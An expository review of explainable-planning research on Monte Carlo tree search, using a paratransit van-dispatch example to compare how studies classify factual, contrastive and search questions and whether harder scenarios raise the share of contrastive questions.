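# What people ask about an autonomous system's decisions, and whether harder scenarios change the mix

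## How a planner reaches a decision and what can be asked about it

A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Planners dispatch vehicles, play board games and run drilling equipment, and the people who work with their decisions often want to know more than the decision itself. Researchers in explainable planning study what those people ask and how a system could answer. Some of them study the question mix, which is the share of each kind of question among those people ask or choose. Designers can use the mix to decide which answers to build first, and can prepare for harder cases if they know how it shifts.

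### One dispatch decision

Paratransit is a van service for passengers who cannot use ordinary buses. Suppose a passenger requests a trip and three vans are available, one blue, one green and one red. The red van is nearest, but the planner assigns the blue one. A dispatcher looking at the map could reasonably ask why. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this as its running example.

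The dispatcher might start with a factual question, such as "Will the passenger arrive late in the blue van?" A factual question is about what is, was or will be true under the decision taken. A good answer gives the chance of a delay, its likely size and its cause. In a sample answer from An and colleagues, the planner has simulated about 150 possible futures. The passenger arrives late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes, mainly because the van makes about four other stops on the way.

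A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?", as in "Why the blue van rather than the red one, which is closer?" The answer has to name a difference between the two. If the red van were full, that fact alone would be enough, and the explainer that An and colleagues built checks for broken rules before it compares efficiency. Their sample answer for a van that breaks no rule gives a composite score of 192 for the recommended vehicle and 35 for the alternative. It then attributes the gap to more trips served and better punctuality, which explain the choice better than the scores do because dispatchers don't work in composite scores.

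The dispatcher could also ask what the planner examined and how thoroughly, or ask it to examine an option further. Both are search questions. One example is "How closely did the planner look at the red van, and would more searching change the choice?" A good answer includes how much searching the option originally got, how much more the planner has now done, and whether the recommendation held. The sample answer from An and colleagues gives results from 74 new simulated futures. The passenger arrives about 33 minutes too early in 84% of them, and the recommendation stands. The answer omits how many futures the original search simulated for that van, which a dispatcher would need to judge whether 74 is a lot.

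### States, actions and rewards

A planner may pass over the nearest van because of passengers who have not called yet. Wilbur, Kadir and colleagues (2022) built such a planner in *An Online Approach to Solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem*, working with the transit agency of Chattanooga, Tennessee, which serves about 200 paratransit requests a day. An and colleagues took their data and much of their model from this planner.

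Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions made under uncertainty. A *state* contains whatever matters at the moment of decision: the new request and each van's position, route and passengers taken on. An *action* assigns the new request to a van and updates the routes. A *reward* is a number that scores the action, here 1 if the fleet can serve the request within its time limits and 0 if it cannot. The vans then drive on until another request arrives, and the planner decides again from the new state. It aims for the largest total reward over the day.

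Suppose only the red van can reach the north side of town by four o'clock, when a request usually comes in from there. Sending either van now earns an immediate reward of 1, so a planner that considered only that reward would rate them equally. But sending the red van probably forfeits a later reward, while sending the blue van probably earns both. Wilbur and colleagues measure a van's spare time as a budget, which is the time left in its working day minus the time its route has at least one passenger on board. A van with 240 minutes left and passengers aboard for 150 of them has a budget of 90 minutes.

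The number of possible actions depends on the rules. Wilbur and colleagues let vans swap passengers they have not yet picked up, which gives a fleet of five vans about 10²² possible actions at a typical decision. An and colleagues forbid swaps and insert each new trip at the quickest point in a van's route, so a fleet of three vans has at most three possible actions. (Their reward also adds weighted terms for pickup and drop-off times.) Even with only three choices per request, ten successive requests allow 59,049 sequences of actions, not counting variation in where the requests come from.

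### Monte Carlo tree search

No planner can check all of that in the time a caller will wait. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method that simulates many possible futures and spends most effort on the promising ones. It builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action, with the present situation at the root. Totis, Pozanco and Borrajo (2025), in *Unveiling Interesting Insights*, give the usual four steps, which in the dispatch case run as follows:

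1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows branches it has already built until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new node there, for instance the state in which the blue van has this passenger and the green van has the next one.
3. **Simulation.** From the new node it plays the day forward with a cheap rule. The planner of Wilbur and colleagues draws imaginary requests from a model of past trips and gives each to the van with the best immediate value.
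4. **Backpropagation.** It carries the result back up the path, adding one to the visit count of each node and updating its average reward.

The loop repeats until time runs out, then the planner takes the action with the best average score. One imagined day of requests could be misleading, so Wilbur and colleagues grow a separate tree for each of many imagined days and average the scores across the trees.

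Everything turns on how the selection step chooses a branch. The most common rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). For every action *a* available in state *s*, the search computes

Q(s,a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

and follows the action with the largest result. Q(s,a) is the average reward so far from simulations that took action *a* in state *s*. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the state, N(s,a) is the number of times it took that action there, and ln is the natural logarithm. C is a constant that sets the weight of the square-root term; Totis and colleagues give √2, about 1.41, as the typical value when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A good record raises Q(s,a), while a small visit count raises the square-root term, so an option can earn a simulation either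 by doing well or by having had little attention.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from the current state, and the reward is the fraction of the day's remaining requests that the fleet serves. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, so the square-root term for the red van, which has 15 visits, is 1.41 × √(4.61/15), or about 0.78.

| Van | Average reward Q(s,a) | Visits N(s,a) | C × square root | Sum |
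|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.90 | 60 | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| Green | 0.50 | 25 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Red | 0.30 | 15 | 0.78 | 1.08 |

The blue van gets the next simulation. If the averages don't change, it also gets roughly the hundred after that, because its sum does not fall below the green van's until it has about 167 visits. At that point, the red van still has its original 15 visits.

### Why the search learns little about rejected options

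A longer search adds relatively few visits to the weaker options. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the expected number of visits to a weaker option grows at most with the logarithm of the total number of simulations, and that this limit is lower for options whose value is further below the best. Going from a thousand simulations to a million only doubles the logarithm. They also proved that the visits never stop, so the search always has some chance of correcting an early mistake.

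In practice, visit counts can be very uneven. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) reports them for several board-game positions, using enhanced versions of MCTS. In one Breakthrough position, the search ran 7,351 iterations and visited the chosen move 5,146 times and the next best move 197 times. In a position of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, it visited the chosen move 1,111 times and one of the rejected moves 5 times.

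Five simulations are very weak evidence that a move is bad. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, point out that the search can neglect an option for a long time merely because another option did better by chance in its first few samples. This is a problem for explainers, because contrastive questions are about the part of the tree with the least evidence. The remedy is tree expansion, which runs more simulations from an option that the first search examined too little. Baier and Kaisers give users a "why not" command, which compares the chosen action with a named alternative, and a "think about" command, which makes the program search the alternative further and report whether its recommendation has changed.

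Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, move that choice from the user to the system. Their program takes a question in ordinary language and checks whether the existing tree holds enough evidence to answer it. If not, it runs more simulations from the relevant node. The check was correct for all 21 questions in their test, but the test was small and used questions they had written themselves about an agent crossing a slippery grid. The check also still relied on hand-made rules and a person in the loop. A dispatcher who asks such a system "Why not the red van?" may start a new search without having asked for one. Questions can be classified either by their wording or by the work needed to answer them.

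### Fact, foil and scope

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) takes two terms for contrastive questions from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The *fact* is what happened, here assigning the blue van, and the *foil* is the alternative that did not happen, such as assigning the red van.

In an explicit contrast, the asker names the foil, as in "Why the blue van rather than the red one?" In an implicit contrast, the listener, or the researcher who later sorts the questions, has to supply it. "Why did the blue van get this trip?" could mean "rather than the red van", "rather than a later trip" or "rather than no van at all". Each needs a different answer. "It can get there within the time limit" explains why the planner did not refuse the trip, but if the red van could also get there in time, it doesn't tell a dispatcher why the planner chose the blue van over the red one. Krarup,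 Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell a well-known story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was, which explained why he robbed banks rather than other places but not why he robbed anything.

Researchers disagree about whether every "why" question implies a foil. According to Miller, most authors in the area think it does, and think that people are good at inferring the foil from language and tone. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think some questions are about a plain fact, usually asked out of curiosity, and call for the unbroken chain of causes behind it. Lu and colleagues give "Why did the agent choose Up at the current state?" as an example of a contrastive question although it names no alternative, and a stricter researcher would leave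 it out. The counting rule alone can therefore change the share of contrastive questions.

Questions also differ in scope. Local questions concern one decision, such as "Why did the blue van get this trip?", and global questions concern how the system decides in general, such as "How does the planner weigh punctuality against the number of trips served?" *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (2025) uses much the same division and defines 26 types of local question. Krarup and colleagues report that users in a project to automate drilling at first asked mostly global questions, to check that the planner's model was right. Once they understood and trusted it, they were more likely to ask local questions about specific actions and their alternatives. The mix of questions can therefore change because people have grown used to a system, even if its decisions are as hard as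 before.

### Asking, picking and liking

Studies of what people want explained measure three different things that are easily confused. Some collect the questions people ask in their own words, as Krarup and colleagues did. Others record which questions people pick from a prepared list. A third group has people rate or compare answers to find out which they like. The 2024 dispatch experiment by An and colleagues used the second and third methods.

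The three can differ for a single decision. A dispatcher may want to ask whether the red van's driver is on a break, but cannot pick that question if it isn't on the list. Another may never think to ask about the red van but still like a detailed answer about it. A third may ask "Why not the red van?", get two composite scores in reply and dislike them. A high rating for contrastive answers is therefore weak evidence that people often ask contrastive questions, and people may pick a question often because of what else was on the list.

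An and colleagues report that participants mostly picked factual questions in the simpler scenarios and picked contrastive ones more often in the complex scenarios. The general claim to test is that the share of contrastive questions rises with scenario complexity, meaning the number of options, interacting constraints and successive decisions. If a dispatcher asks four factual and two contrastive questions about an easy decision, and six factual and three contrastive questions about a hard one, the number of contrastive questions rises by half but their share stays at one third, which would not support the claim.

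## How researchers sort the questions

Researchers need categories before they can measure the mix of questions. Krarup and colleagues drew theirs from questions that people had written, but many classifications come from philosophy or from what a particular program can answer. Most classifications label "Why the blue van rather than the green one?" as contrastive. They differ on many similar questions, such as "What if we sent the green van?", so the measured share of contrastive questions can change even when people ask exactly the same things.

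### What the person wants to know

Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to what they sense about a user's situation, like a phone that mutes itself during a meeting. They distinguished five types of question. A dispatcher whose planner has just chosen the blue van could ask one of each:

- What: "Which van did the planner choose?"
- Why: "Why did it choose the blue van?"
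- Why not: "Why didn't it choose the green van?"
- What if: "Which van would it choose if the green van had another free seat?"
- How to: "What would have to change for it to choose the green van?"

In a "what if" question, the dispatcher proposes a change and asks what the system would decide, while in a "how to" question, the dispatcher names a decision and asks what change would lead to it.

Miller uses only three classes (what, how and why) and separates them by the reasoning an answer requires. Answering a "what" question requires inferring from observed events which other events may also have happened. Answering a "how" question requires imagining a change to the situation and checking whether the event would still happen. "Why" questions need the most sophisticated reasoning, because answering them requires mentally undoing what happened and simulating other causes. Miller adapted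 this scheme from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", which ranks kinds of causal reasoning by difficulty.

Miller groups "what if" questions with "how" questions, and describes both "what" and "how" questions as factual. A researcher following Miller would therefore count "What if we sent the green van?" as a factual question, while one following Lim and Dey would count it separately.

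Van Bouwel and Weber divide the "why" questions further. Miller lists their types as plain-fact questions, which have no foil, and three kinds of contrast. A dispatcher can contrast two properties of one thing ("Why did this trip go to the blue van rather than the green one?"), two different things ("Why did the blue van get a trip when the green van got none?"), or one thing at two times ("Why did this passenger get the green van last week and the blue van today?"). These contrasts can need very different answers. If the blue van was in the garage last week, the answer to the last question has nothing to do with how the planner searched.

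*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) gives a more practical list. The scoresheet is a form on which a buyer or assessor records which questions a system can answer. It has separate boxes for the factual questions "Did?" and "Will?", and for "Why?", "Why not?" and contrastive questions. Three more boxes cover hypothetical questions, namely "what if", "how to be" (which changes would produce a given outcome) and "how to still be" (which changes would leave the outcome as it is). "Why not the green van?" and "Why the blue van rather than the green one?" can therefore go in different boxes, although Winikoff and colleagues note that people often leave the "rather than" part unspoken. Anyone counting contrastive questions would have to decide whether to add the "Why not?" and contrastive boxes together.

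### What the planner has to do

Other researchers started from the planner and asked what it would need to do to answer. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, wrote about planners that work out a whole sequence of actions from a model before anyone carries it out. They listed six questions, here slightly shortened:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else?
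3. Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than the one I had in mind?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan at this point?
6. Why do I not need to replan at this point?

They use "Why did you do that?" to show that a short question can have different meanings. In a long plan, the person may not see what a step is for, and naming the later step it makes possible is enough to answer them. One planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, hours before there was any visible need, because the evening peak would leave the network too heavily loaded to reconfigure. In a short plan, the purpose of each step is easier to see, so the person more likely means "I would have done something else".

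The same words would then count as a plain question in a long plan and as an implicit contrast in a short one. In a study that makes its scenarios harder by lengthening the plans, this effect would lower the share of contrastive questions. In the 2024 dispatch experiment, the reported share rose instead.

In the second question, the person states the alternative. According to Fox and colleagues, a good answer shows that this alternative has a flaw or is no better than the plan. The system therefore has to know how the person measures "better", since one plan may take longer and cost less. The person gives that measure in the third question. If it differs from the one the planner used, pointing out the difference can be enough. For example, the system could answer that the green van would save fuel, but the planner was maximizing the number of trips served.

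To compare the alternatives, they propose following the original plan up to the point of disagreement, carrying out the person's action there, and planning again from the result. But the planner may then undo the person's action, for instance by putting the passenger on the green van and moving her to the blue one at the next stop. Programmers can prevent it from returning to the state where the person stepped in, though it may still rejoin the original plan a few steps later. In that case, the system can add up the costs of the two routes to the point where they meet and report both totals.

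*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) turns such questions into constraints. If someone asks why the plan leaves out an action, the system adds a constraint that the plan must include it, plans again, and compares the two plans. "Why A rather than B?" becomes one constraint that forbids A and another that requires B. The person can keep adding questions about the same plan until the comparison covers what they wanted to know. This makes questions harder to count, because a person who is puzzled by a single decision may produce three or four formal questions.

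None of the six questions that Fox and colleagues list is about the search itself. They mention one only in passing, when they discuss planners that can stop at any time and return the best plan so far. People might ask, for example, whether another ten minutes would produce a significantly better plan. MCTS is such a planner, and a dispatcher has good reason to ask this question.

Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, show that a contrastive question can have an answer about the search. They studied programs that work out how a robot should move, and distinguished two kinds of question. Failure questions ask why the planner found no path, and contrastive questions ask why it returned path A rather than the path B that the user expected. For the answers, however, they describe six kinds of explanation:

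- path A costs less;
- path B breaks a constraint;
- the planner's settings kept it from finding B;
- the robot's design rules B out;
- something in the surroundings rules B out;
- B is impossible as the user drew it, so the system offers a similar path and asks whether the user meant that one.

In one of Brandão and colleagues' simulated tests, a robot had to reach a shelf, and the planner had 10 seconds to find a path. The researchers then played the part of a user who had expected the robot to go around the left side of a table. They ran the planner for longer, and after about 30 seconds it found a second path, close to the expected one. The system explained that it had chosen the first path because it had too little time, and that it would have found the second with 30 seconds. When the researchers showed this explanation to 29 experienced roboticists, three commented that it should also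 include why the second path takes longer to find.

The truthful answer to "Why not the green van?" may be that the system's search barely covered that option. Researchers who sort questions by wording would count this one as contrastive, while those who sort by the content of the answer would count it as a question about the search.

The robot study also shows that foils can be hard to state. A dispatcher only has to name a van, but the user of a robot arm has to specify a path through space. The researchers did this by setting points along the path by hand, a method they considered unsuitable for non-experts. People will probably ask fewer contrastive questions when stating the alternative takes that much work, even if they want the answer.

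### The three types in the dispatch experiment

An and colleagues divide dispatchers' questions into factual questions, contrastive questions and questions with tree expansion. They summarize these as "Why?", "Why Not?" and "What If?", but only "Why Not?" describes its category well.

An and colleagues' template for factual questions lets a dispatcher ask whether, under the current assignment, the van will pick up or drop off a passenger too early or too late. The paper's other examples include whether the route respects the van's capacity and whether the van has enough fuel. These are all yes-or-no questions, which would go under "Will?" or "Did?" on Winikoff and colleagues' form. The answers explain why a passenger will be late, such as because of the van's other stops, but not why the planner chose the blue van. An and colleagues expect dispatchers to ask why the planner recommended a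 particular action, yet none of their templates lets them ask it. Their result about factual questions means that people in the simpler scenarios mostly asked whether something would go wrong, but a reader who relied on the gloss would conclude that they mostly asked "why".

In the contrastive template, the dispatcher names another vehicle and asks why the passenger did not get it. Because this foil is always explicit, the questions are easy to sort, but the experiment cannot show how often people would have left the foil for the listener to work out.

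The third type has two main wordings. The dispatcher either asks the system to say more about assigning the passenger to another vehicle, or asks whether it would change its recommendation if it thought more about that option. Neither is a "what if" question in Lim and Dey's sense, because the dispatcher cannot change the circumstances by, say, closing a bridge or adding a seat. The paper uses several names for this type, including "alternative plan explanations", "queries with tree expansion" and "queries with path expansion".

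The name "questions about the search process" doesn't quite fit this third type, because it describes how the system answers, which is by searching, rather than what the dispatcher wants to know. A dispatcher who asks to hear more about the green van may only want to know when it would arrive or whether it has a wheelchair lift. There is also no template for asking how many futures the planner simulated for the green van. The second wording is closer, because it concerns whether the recommendation would stay the same after more searching, but it still does not cover how thorough the first search was.

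The third type counts as a search question in this report, but it covers only requests to examine an option further. If many people pick it, that shows they are interested in particular alternatives, but not how many of them wonder whether the planner searched properly, since they could not have asked that.

The second and third types are also hard to tell apart. Both concern an alternative that the dispatcher names. To justify tree expansion, An and colleagues describe a user who suspects that the planner rejected an option because it had explored that option too little. That user could just as well ask "Why not?" about that option.

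Suppose that people choose five factual questions, two contrastive questions and three tree-expansion questions in an easy scenario, and five factual, four contrastive and one tree-expansion in a hard scenario. The share of contrastive questions doubles from 20% to 40%, but half the questions concern an alternative in both scenarios, so people may only have switched from one wording to the other. Readers need the counts for all three types to tell such a switch from a rise in questions about alternatives.

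### The evidence each kind of question needs

Researchers can also sort questions by the evidence needed to answer them. LogiEx, the system in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, uses three levels. Base-level evidence comes directly from one node of the search tree. Derived evidence combines information from many nodes, at different depths or on different branches. Comparison evidence comes from comparing two branches and checking them with formal logic.

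The worked example of 100 simulations, in which the blue van had 60 visits, the green van 25 and the red van 15, illustrates all three kinds of question. The system reads one number from one node to find out how many simulations went to the green van. It has to go through everything below the blue branch to find out whether the passenger will be late in the blue van. If the passenger arrives late in 6 of those 60 simulations, the estimated chance of being late is 10%. To answer "Why not the green van?", the system compares the average rewards of both branches, which were 0.90 for blue and 0.50 for green.

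This order differs from the one Miller gives for reasoning. If the green van is full, a single fact answers the "why not" question, but the factual question about lateness may require hundreds of nodes. A designer who builds the factual answers first because they sound easier may find them harder than expected.

Someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough before judging whether a recorded tree contains it. Suppose the results for the green van vary from one simulation to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be off, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of simulations. This is only a rough guide, because MCTS simulations influence one another. With 25 simulations, the standard error is 0.3/√25, or 0.06, and the gap of 0.40 between the two vans is more than six times as large. With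 only 4 simulations, the standard error would be 0.15. A gap of 0.40 would still suggest that blue is better, but a gap of 0.10 would mean very little. In that last case, answering "Why not the green van?" honestly would require running more simulations first.

Some questions always need new simulations. For example, the record of a finished search can't show whether a longer search would have changed the recommendation, so answering that question requires tree expansion.

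The old search tree cannot answer a "what if" question about changed circumstances, such as a closed bridge, because it contains no future in which the bridge is closed. *LogiEx* (2026) describes a later version of the same system that runs a new search when users pose such a condition. "What If?", which was only a gloss in 2024, is now a type of question that users can ask the planner.

For global questions, such as how the planner weighs punctuality against the number of trips, LogiEx looks up passages in a text of about 3,000 words on paratransit, MCTS and the planner's rules instead of using the tree. The text is divided into 34 chunks, and the system uses only those that are relevant enough to the question.

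### One question in every scheme

The table shows where "Why not the green van?" falls in each classification. Some entries rest on analogy. For example, Brandão and colleagues sort questions about robot paths, so their entry treats the choice of van as if it were a path.

| Scheme | Type of question | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and Dey | Why not | The conditions that counted against the green van |
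| Miller | Why | The difference between the fact and the foil |
| Van Bouwel and Weber | Contrast between two properties of one trip | What separates the two assignments |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Why not, about a past decision | The system's actual reasons |
| Fox and colleagues | Why didn't you do something else? | A new plan that begins with the green van |
| *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* | Why does the plan leave out this action? | A new plan that must use the green van |
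| Brandão and colleagues | Contrastive | Costs, constraints or a different search, among others |
| An and colleagues | Contrastive | The recorded tree, checked for broken rules and then for efficiency |
| *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* | Local question about one decision | A comparison of two branches |
| Lu and colleagues | Contrastive | The recorded tree, plus new simulations if it holds too little |

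The labels differ, but nearly every scheme treats this question as one about a rejected alternative. The schemes agree less when the wording changes slightly. "Why the blue van?" is a plain "why" question for Lim and Dey, a contrastive question for Lu and colleagues, and a question without a template for An and colleagues. "Tell me more about the green van" has its own type in the dispatch experiment, but fits poorly in any scheme made for "why" questions. "How many futures did you simulate for the green van?" is worded as a factual question, but its subject is the search.

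Lu and colleagues include a similar hybrid in their test set, a question about what the agent's strategy would look like if the search had explored the action Left. They call it a counterfactual, and it is worded as a "what if" question, but the imagined change is to the search itself. A study that sorted questions by wording would group it with the questions about closed bridges and extra seats, and would not record that the person was asking about something the planner had neglected.

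### Leaving the sorting to a program

When people type questions freely instead of choosing from a menu, the system has to sort the questions itself. LogiEx uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, for part of this sorting. The language model first classifies each question as local or global. It then assigns each local question to one of the 26 types and uses worked examples for that type to rewrite the question as a statement in formal logic. An ordinary program checks the statement against the search tree and returns a number or a yes or no. The language model then turns the result into a readable answer.

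The developers wrote 620 questions by hand to test the system and ran each three times. They scored the answers with FactCC, which automatically checks whether a text is consistent with a reference. With a single attempt per question, 42% of answers from the language model GPT-4o passed without the logic, compared with 72% for LogiEx using a GPT model. For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the figures were 26% and 68%.

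The logic helped, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed the FactCC check. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* gives no separate score for the sorting step, even though the developers had prepared the correct category for every question. Readers therefore can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a misread question, a faulty logic statement or a badly written final paragraph. Some of the failures may also be FactCC's own mistakes, since it is a trained model.

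Lu and colleagues did measure how well their system sorted questions. To avoid the logic templates, which experts have to rewrite whenever the planning problem changes, they had a language model, Llama 3.3, read each question and work directly with the recorded tree. The slippery grid in their test was FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which the agent also has to avoid holes in the ice. The model had to identify four things for each of the 21 questions.

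| What the model had to identify | Correct out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 | 85.7% |
| State the question was about | 20 | 95.2% |
| Action the question was about | 15 | 71.4% |
| Path the question was about | 19 | 90.5% |

The weakest result is also the most important one for contrastive questions. Recognising a "why not" question doesn't help if the dispatcher asks about the green van and the system looks up the red one. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the 21 questions the model got entirely right, but the number must be between 9 and 15, because at least 6 questions had an error and there were 12 errors in all.

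The percentages are also very uncertain because there were only 21 questions. If these were a random sample of what users ask, the 95% confidence interval would be about 65% to 95% for the type of question and about 50% to 86% for the action. But the researchers wrote the questions themselves, and real users are likely to be vaguer. On the other hand, the best language models available at the end of 2026 are far ahead of those in both tests and would probably sort more accurately.

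Sorting errors can distort a question mix if they run mostly in one direction. Suppose 40 of 100 questions are contrastive, and a program mistakes 15% of those for factual questions but makes no errors the other way. It will count 34 contrastive questions. If people name their foils more clearly in hard scenarios and the program then makes no mistakes, it will count all 40, and the contrastive share will seem to rise even though only the wording changed. Lu and colleagues do not say which types their model confused, so readers cannot tell whether its errors ran mostly in one direction.

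Even a system that sorts a question correctly can answer it badly. Lu and colleagues print one full answer to a question about why the agent chose Left. The system identified the action and the state, and reported that Left had the best average value, at −0.733, against −0.761 for Right and −0.789 for Down. It then gave high risk as a reason for rejecting the other two, citing 34.1% for Down and 60.0% for Right. But when it listed the risks again a few lines later, it gave 78.4% for Down and 58.4% for Left.

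The two risk figures for Down lead to opposite conclusions. If the risk was 78.4%, Left was the safer choice and the explanation makes sense. If it was 34.1%, Down was much safer than Left, and risk was a reason not to choose Left. A user would have to open the search tree to find out which figure is right, and the explanation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Lu and colleagues checked whether their 21 answers mentioned the key evidence, which would not necessarily catch this, because an answer can mention a risk figure that is wrong. By that check, 19 of the 21 answers included evidence about risk. The paper's text and table give different counts for the other items. The text has 15 answers that correctly mention the agent's action, while the table has 16. For the action that the user asked about, the text has 16 out of 18 and the table 19 out of 19. The researchers criticise the printed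 answer for being long-winded and for discussing only two of the alternatives without explaining why it left out the rest, but they do not mention the two risk figures for Down.

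## Why harder scenarios might change what people ask

The measured share of contrastive questions depends partly on how researchers classify questions, but there are also reasons to expect people to ask for more contrasts when decisions get harder. The reason An and colleagues give is that people find contrastive explanations more useful as scenarios become more complex. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested more specific causes, including the number of alternatives, the length of a full answer, and surprise. These causes lead to different predictions, and some other considerations suggest no shift, or a shift toward fewer contrastive questions.

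### More options mean more foils

The simplest argument starts from the number of options:

1. A harder scenario has more alternatives to the planner's decision.
2. Every alternative is a possible foil.
3. People with more foils to choose from ask more contrastive questions, while the number of their other questions stays about the same.
4. Therefore, the share of contrastive questions rises with complexity.

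Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, illustrates how the number of foils, or alternatives the asker might have in mind, grows with the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer has only one foil, but the name of an object in a photograph has many. Someone who asks why a program labeled an object an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, may want to know why it didn't choose a chickadee, or why it didn't choose a pair of denim pants.

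In the dispatch case, when there are three vans and one request, the planner's decision has two alternatives. With five vans and four successive requests, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences of assignments if any van can take any request, so the planner's choice has 624 alternatives. Most of the growth comes from the extra requests. Increasing only the number of vans gives 4 alternatives, while increasing only the number of requests gives 80.

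However, a dispatcher can't see most of those 624 alternatives. When the first passenger calls, the other three have not called yet, so the only foils on the map are the four other vans. "Why not the red van?" covers the 125 sequences that begin with the red van, and asking about all four rejected vans would cover 500. The remaining 124 begin with the blue van, as planned, and differ only later, so the dispatcher has little reason to think of them. The dispatcher's obvious foils have therefore grown only from 2 to 4, while the planner's alternatives have grown from 2 to 624.

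The number of other questions probably doesn't stay the same either, because each added van brings new facts to ask about. If a dispatcher asks one contrastive question about each rejected van and three factual questions about the chosen one, going from three vans to five raises the contrastive share from 2 in 5 (40%) to 4 in 7 (57%). If the dispatcher instead asks one factual question about every van, the share rises only from 2 in 5 to 4 in 9 (44%). An and colleagues' sample menu has three factual questions about the chosen van and one "why not" question for each of the others, so adding vans could add contrastive questions but not factual ones.

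### A full answer gets longer

Another argument concerns the work of giving and understanding an answer:

1. A full explanation of a decision has to rule out every alternative.
2. A contrastive explanation only has to rule out the foil.
3. Harder scenarios have more alternatives, so full explanations get longer while contrastive ones stay about the same length.
4. People prefer to ask questions whose answers they can take in.
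5. Therefore, they ask more contrastive questions as scenarios get harder.

The comparison between the two kinds of explanation goes back to Lipton. Miller illustrates it with an imaginary program that tells spiders, beetles, bees and flies apart by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. An explanation of why the program classified something as a beetle rather than a spider only has to include the six legs. Without a foil (the alternative, here the spider), the explanation would have to include everything that makes the animal a beetle.

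If each alternative in the dispatch case fails for a different reason, a full explanation needs 2 reasons in the small scenario and 624 in the large one. A contrastive explanation may need only one reason in either scenario. At five seconds per reason, the full explanation would take 10 seconds in the small scenario and 52 minutes in the large one.

But 624 is an upper limit, because alternatives often fail for the same reason. If the first passenger uses a wheelchair and only the blue van has a lift, that alone rules out all 500 sequences that begin with another van. Similarly, in Miller's simplified table, the beetle is the only animal with two eyes, so one fact separates it from the other three. Only the fly needs two facts, such as its five eyes and two wings. A full explanation gets much longer only if the added alternatives fail for different reasons.

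A more serious problem is that this argument compares contrastive questions only with open "why" questions, such as "Why the blue van?", and not with factual ones. The answer to "Will the passenger arrive late?" is about as long with thirty vans as with three. If the argument is right, people should replace open "why" questions with contrastive ones and go on asking factual questions as before. An and colleagues had no template for open "why" questions, so the growing length of full explanations does not explain the result of their dispatch experiment well.

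### Harder decisions may be more surprising

The third argument is about expectations:

1. People tend to ask "why" when something surprises them.
2. What they expected instead becomes the foil.
3. A planner's decisions break people's expectations more often in hard scenarios.
4. Therefore, people ask more contrastive questions in hard scenarios.

Good evidence links surprise to "why" questions. Miller cites several studies in which people tended to ask about events they found abnormal or unexpected. In automated drilling, for example, King's College London describes a planner in software that the drilling company Schlumberger has installed at nearly 30 rigs. Derek Long, a computer scientist at the college, says human drillers often push the tool harder to get through parts of a hole faster, and end up less efficient overall. A driller who sees the planner pushing less hard already has an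 alternative in mind, and could ask, "Why not push harder here?"

People can find a foil without having a plan of their own. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 people 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. One group picked the alternative they thought the asker had in mind. Three other groups saw matching alternatives and each made a different judgment about them: which could happen next, which was closest to what happened, or which could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match), followed by judgments of closeness (0.62) and of what people expected in advance (0.58).

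A dispatcher with no idea which van to send can therefore still see the blue van drive past the red one and ask why. This supports the surprise argument, because few people will have worked out their own answer to a hard case beforehand. The evidence is indirect, though. The participants were guessing what somebody else meant, and their judgments about what could have happened instead correlated closely with the advance expectations (0.86).

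The premise that hard scenarios break expectations more often is less certain. More options make disagreement more likely. Someone who guesses at random will disagree with the planner two times in three when there are three vans, and four times in five when there are five. But people may also form fewer expectations when a case is hard. If a dispatcher expects a particular van in 90% of easy cases and the planner breaks that expectation 10% of the time, 9% of easy decisions are surprising. In harder cases the figures might be 50% and 40%, making 20% of decisions surprising, and in the hardest 10% and 60%, making 6% surprising. Surprise would then rise and fall as cases got harder, and a study with only two levels of difficulty could find either trend. Foils that people think of after the decision would make the fall less steep.

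### People may be too overwhelmed to name a foil

A person has to think of B before asking "Why not B?", and that takes some understanding of the problem. Weld points out that a person can easily spot a mistake in a short plan for a robot, but that a large search space can be overwhelming. He also notes that users who are confused about the terms a system uses can't ask meaningful "what if" questions. The same is probably true of contrastive questions. A dispatcher facing a dozen vans, two closed bridges and a list of overlapping pickup times may instead ask "When will the van get there?", which requires almost no understanding of the problem. In that case, the share of contrastive questions would fall as scenarios got harder.

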